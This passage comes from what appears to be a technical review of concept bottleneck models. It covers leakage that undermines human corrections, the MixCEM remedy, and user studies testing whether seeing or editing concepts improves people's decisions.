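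In the three-sign task, suppose the label predictor adds up the two listed signs, each +1 or −1, and a side unit that is normally +1 or −1 for the missing sign. It predicts "yes" if the sum is positive. If both listed signs are positive, the sum is at least 1, so the prediction is always "yes". Now suppose noise changes the side unit to −5. The sum is then −3 and the model predicts "no", even though a person has confirmed the two listed signs, which are enough to determine the class.

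*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes a minimum standard that rules this out, called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects the concepts in $S$, the model should do at least as well as the best classifier that knows only those concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_S(y \mid x)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid c_S)\big]$$

Here $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the corrected model gives to the right class, and $P(y \mid c_S)$ is the probability of that class given the corrected concepts alone. In the three-sign task, the right-hand side is 0.75 when both listed signs are corrected.

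Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. With all concepts corrected, ordinary bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Concept embedding models were much less accurate on the noisy images, because correcting a concept in these models selects a list of numbers that still depends on the image.

Their remedy is a model called MixCEM. It gives each concept a fixed list $\bar v_i$ for "present" and another for "absent", and adds an image-dependent part $r_i(x)$ to each. The size of the added part depends on how certain the concept prediction is:

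$$v_i(x) = \bar v_i + \big(1 - H(\hat c_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

$H(\hat c_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. The model keeps 92 percent of the image-dependent part at a probability of 0.99, 28 percent at 0.8, and none at 0.5. Reducing this part when predictions are uncertain makes sense because noisy images gave less certain concept predictions. Training also includes a class loss computed from only the true concepts and the fixed lists, which is a stricter, earlier version of $L_{\text{int}}$.

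With a reduced concept list, MixCEM was about as accurate as a concept embedding model on clean photographs of the birds (74.5 against 74.4 percent). With noise in 5 percent of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM identified 29.7 percent of the species correctly, compared with 24.1 percent for the concept embedding model. Corrections widened the gap, and on noisy animal photographs with few concepts the improvement reached about 48 percent. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but it failed to do so on CIFAR-10 and in some cases on celebrity faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both failures to unreliable concept labels.

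They also used Koh and colleagues' images of birds on swapped backgrounds. With a reduced concept list and all concepts corrected, MixCEM was over ten percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections. With the complete list and no corrections, another model that represents concepts by fixed lists did better than MixCEM.

The remedy depends on the encoder being less certain about unusual images. If the encoder is confidently wrong, the misleading image-dependent part stays at nearly full strength. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that if the noise also prevents the expert from recognising a concept, nobody can correct it.

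In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections on unfamiliar images, but sets such safety concerns aside as general weaknesses of neural networks. That is fair for uncorrected predictions, since noise harms every network. But in the 2025 experiments, correcting all the concepts removed the effect of the noise from an ordinary bottleneck and not from the leaky models, so the weakness in corrections does come from leakage.

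## What people gain from seeing and correcting concepts

In most experiments with corrections, a program replaced the model's concept scores with values from a dataset. Real users have to notice a wrong score first, and they have their own opinion about the picture. Only a few studies have tested whether people make better decisions when they can see or edit a model's concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the largest of these studies, two online experiments with 705 participants in total.

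### Telling two sparrows apart

In the first of the two experiments described here, 342 people each sorted ten photographs into Le Conte's sparrows and Savannah sparrows, after looking at three examples of each species. One group worked unaided. A second group saw the label that a bottleneck model had predicted. A third group also saw six boxes, each representing a concept such as "striped chest", coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The fourth group could click on a box to change it and see whether the label changed. The model was right about eight of each person's ten photographs, and nobody learned whether their own answers were right.

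| Support | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the other columns and could be off by about five points because of rounding.)

Both concept groups were significantly more accurate than the unaided group (p = 0.016 and p = 0.005), but the label-only group was not (p = 0.51). Neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so the results don't show that concepts help more than labels alone. Someone who copied the model's label every time would have scored 80 percent.

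The gain also came entirely from photographs that the model classified correctly. On those it misclassified, the unaided group did best, although none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seeing the concepts apparently made people more willing to accept a correct label, but there is no sign that it helped them reject a wrong one.

The two concept groups had another advantage that didn't depend on what the model detected: their instructions listed the six features, showed where on the bird to look for each, and stated which species each one indicated. The other two groups had only the example photographs. Such instructions could raise accuracy without any model, and no group received them alone.

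The exclusions may have made the benefit of support look smaller than it was. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38 percent of the original participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed had been working without support. The people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average.

Two of the six concepts had misleading names. The encoder learned "brown crown" and "buff nape" from the CUB collection's labels, but participants were shown "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". A crest is a tuft of feathers of any colour, and the nape is the back of the neck. Bogani and colleagues describe the new names as slight revisions that make the concepts easier to interpret. However, a participant who compared the "crested head" box with the photograph was checking a property that the model had never learned to detect. No group saw the original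 names, so the effect of the renaming on people's answers is unknown.

### The people who edited

Of the 86 people who could edit the concepts, 30 never did. The other 56 averaged 86 percent, compared with 79 percent for the label-only group, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049).

This comparison isn't fair, because people chose whether to edit, and careful people may be more likely to do so. The published averages suggest this happened. If the whole group averaged 83 percent and the editors 86, the 30 who never edited must have averaged about 77. These 30 saw the same boxes as the group with fixed concepts, which averaged 82, so they were apparently weaker or less careful than most. If a similar third of the fixed-concept group also scored 77 percent, the other two thirds must have scored about 85 percent without editing anything, almost as much as the editors.

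Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference in their other experiment, on emails. Their tables weaken this argument. Leaving out the non-editors raised the odds ratio of a right answer, relative to the unaided group, from 1.98 to 2.69 for the sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 for the emails. The increase for the emails is smaller but not negligible.

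Comparing photographs instead of people gives better evidence. Participants answered correctly on 88 percent of the photographs where they edited at least one concept and 79 percent of the others, and a clear difference remained among participants who edited at least once. They also chose their edits well, changing 33 percent of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5 percent of those it got right. But participants chose which photographs to edit, and the species may also be easy to see in a photograph with an obvious mistake in its boxes.

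### Fraudulent emails

In the email experiment, which had the same design, 363 people decided whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know this task better than they know sparrows, but concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" were vaguer than the sparrow concepts. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 percent of the labels for the sparrows and 74 percent for the emails.

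Accuracy was 76 percent unaided, 81 percent with the label, and 83 percent with either form of concepts. All three kinds of support improved accuracy, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Editing made no difference here, with people right about 82 percent of the emails on which they edited a concept and 83 percent of the others.

When the model got an email wrong, people who saw only the wrong label were right 55 percent of the time. People who also saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, about as often as people without any support. They may have seen from the boxes that the model had misread the message. An explanation should ideally help in this way, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.047, the group with editable concepts saw the same boxes but did not significantly beat the label-only group, and the sparrow experiment found nothing similar.

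Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in all three respects, and one used text while the other used pictures, so it is impossible to tell from them which differences mattered.

The effects on confidence and trust were small. In the sparrow experiment, people with editable concepts were more confident in their answers than unaided people, with medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the email experiment, confidence did not differ between groups. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly in either experiment. However, people who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a human novice (medians of 4 against 5 for the sparrows, and 3.5 against 4 for the emails).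 This was only one of eight statements, but the result held in both experiments. Their lower rating may be reasonable, since the model was wrong a fifth of the time and they had looked at its mistakes.

Wrong concepts may also make people reject correct labels. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows, each wrong box lowered by 28 percent the odds that someone with fixed concepts would accept a correct label. People who could edit the concepts showed no such drop. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the 28 percent drop on its own could easily be due to chance.

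### How many concepts a person can use

Six concepts is a short list compared with the 112 in the bird models of Koh and colleagues, or the thousands in some later models. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested longer lists with 125 online workers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see in photographs of places, from a list of 8, 16 or 32, depending on the group. A program then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible classes, and the class with the highest sum counted as the worker's prediction of the model's output. A fourth group saw example photographs of each class instead of concepts.

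| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts leads to the model's actual output, so anyone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore lowered scores by about 35 points. An explanation can be completely accurate about the model and still fail if its reader can't tell whether the photograph contains a "sconce". The concept explanations' small advantage over example photographs may be due to chance, because scores within each group had a standard deviation of 22 to 30 points.

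The paper recommends fewer than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a question about preferences, in which 82 percent of the workers chose lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 percent chose 64. In the test itself, recognition declined gradually with no threshold, and the main effect of longer lists was to slow workers down.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether networks could plausibly be using the concepts that appear in their explanations. They trained a simple classifier for each concept and measured its average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it. They adjusted the measure to treat all concepts and classes as equally rare. For scenes, the median was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for classes. For birds, it was 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent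 for species.

One method explained the class "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. The network scored 43.3 percent on bathrooms, 39.9 on toilets and only 11.1 on bathtubs. A network that detects bathrooms much better than bathtubs probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. It is at least as likely that evidence for a bathroom helps it predict a bathtub.

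The comparison favours the classes somewhat. The scene classes had a whole network trained to recognise them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on the features of a network trained for another purpose. (Features from a scene network gave similar results.) The adjustment for rarity also makes the bird figures look worse than they are. If one image in 200 has a concept, and a detector finds 90 percent of these images but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, only 8 percent of the images it flags have the concept. The argument still applies to concept bottlenecks, because training rewards an encoder for inferring a difficult concept from an easy class. Saralajew and colleagues found this pattern in encoders that predicted the features of a bird's body from its head.

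### The same network explained with different photographs

When a method explains a finished network, the explanation depends heavily on the labelled photographs used to define the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, with concepts from two common collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names single units gave very different names to 60 of 123 units when the collection changed. For example, it labelled one unit a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

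Concept activation vectors for the same word were also nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, although most recognised their concepts well. This is weaker evidence than the hockey arena example, because Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with randomly flipped labels that low similarity does not rule out accurate concepts. But a person who read "plaything, road" as the explanation for a hockey arena would learn more about the contents of Pascal than about the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept photographs that resemble the network's training data.

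### Dermatologists and card players

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, but Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recruited twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology for *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Each participant classified ten skin photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. All twelve participants could see the model's concepts and change them with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

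The doctors who saw saliency maps made the right diagnosis 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for those who didn't. Each group had six doctors and made 60 diagnoses, so the difference was only four diagnoses, and it was not significant (p = 0.09). Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who didn't. Every group worked with concepts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the concepts themselves helped.

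Furby and colleagues argue that editing concepts gave the doctors a more realistic level of trust in the model. The doctors agreed with the model on 82 percent of the photographs they left unedited, but with its original label on only 66 percent of those they edited, which is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 percent. However, they may have edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the label. Agreeing with a model 70 percent of the time is also useful only if the model is right in those cases.

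The doctors' edits made the concepts more accurate overall, but the model's own diagnoses generally did not improve. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, by contrast, correcting just two knee concepts clearly helped. One reason may be that the doctors were often exploring. Nearly half of their edits were not simple corrections, and some were later reversed. They also typically changed only two or three of the 22 concepts. Verghese and colleagues showed that correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse, even if every correction is right.

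In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly students and university staff, played the card game Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9 percent of the time. The other had learned from cards with a different design and chose it 81.3 percent of the time. (The paper later gives these figures as 99.8 and 96.4 percent, which are the accuracies for the concepts.)

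| What the players saw | Best move chosen, accurate model | Best move chosen, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, player did not edit | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Here players did better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Being able to edit the concepts brought no significant further gain. With the weaker model, players who edited did much better than those who didn't, but they had again chosen to edit, and each of the experiment's eight groups had only 13 players. With the accurate model, players who could edit, whether or not they did, performed worse on average than those who could only look. Blackjack is also an unusual test of a concept explanation, because players can check most of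 the concepts by reading the cards.

### Saliency maps and concepts in the same test

These experiments do not show whether concepts help people more than saliency maps. Bogani and colleagues had no group with saliency maps, and the doctors and card players saw maps only alongside concepts. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, people saw only maps. Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed test did give maps and concept scores to different people, and the scores helped only those who had received a warning.

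*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) made a more systematic comparison. Participants studied images with a network's predictions and an explanation, then tried to predict the network's output for new images. The CRAFT method discovers concepts automatically and shows each one as a set of image crops, without a name. It can also add a saliency map for each concept. The scores below are participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

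| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT with maps best helped people discover the bias of a network that distinguished huskies from wolves. After three sessions, they predicted the network's output with 95.5 percent accuracy, compared with 84.1 percent for GradCAM and 62.9 percent without explanations. But concepts without maps were only slightly better than GradCAM. For the leaves, the methods hardly differed. For the foxes, where people had to understand complicated errors, no explanation helped, and concepts did worse than most saliency maps. The advantage of concepts therefore depends on the task, and much of it may come from combining them with maps.

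*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also combines them. Participants used an explanation to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced the prediction. The combined explanations worked best, and GradCAM came second. With GradCAM, people recognised 75 percent of the cases in which the border mattered but only 53 percent of those in which it didn't; guessing would give 50 percent. With Integrated Gradients, they did no better than guessing but were the most confident. As in the test with the hospital tags, participants knew in advance which flaw to look for.

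Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested only saliency maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The maps made people aware of some features that a network responded to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images. In a recent user study, Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people whether they could recognise and match the concepts that a map highlighted. People must recognise a concept to use it, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions.

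*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked explanations based on concepts or examples to better results on objective measures and better opinions of the system. Saliency maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers consider this evidence methodologically fragile. Because the comparison is between separate studies, differences in the tasks or models could also explain the results.

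No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of one group shown a bottleneck model's named concepts with those of another group shown only saliency maps of the same model.

### Nobody has tested people with a leaky model

There also seems to be no experiment that showed people a concept model known to leak and measured whether it misled them. Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model had little opportunity to leak, because they trained its two parts independently and the encoder's training photographs included neither species. The model still passed on soft scores while people saw only blue or grey boxes, and the instructions warned that the same boxes could lead to different labels. Furby and colleagues did not measure leakage in their models.

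Such a test would be easy to design with the two 3dshapes models of Parisini and colleagues, which both got every concept and class right although one leaked heavily. With blue and grey boxes, people would see the same explanations and labels from both models. They could notice a difference only by editing the boxes, and in the experiments of Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the people who could edit them never did.
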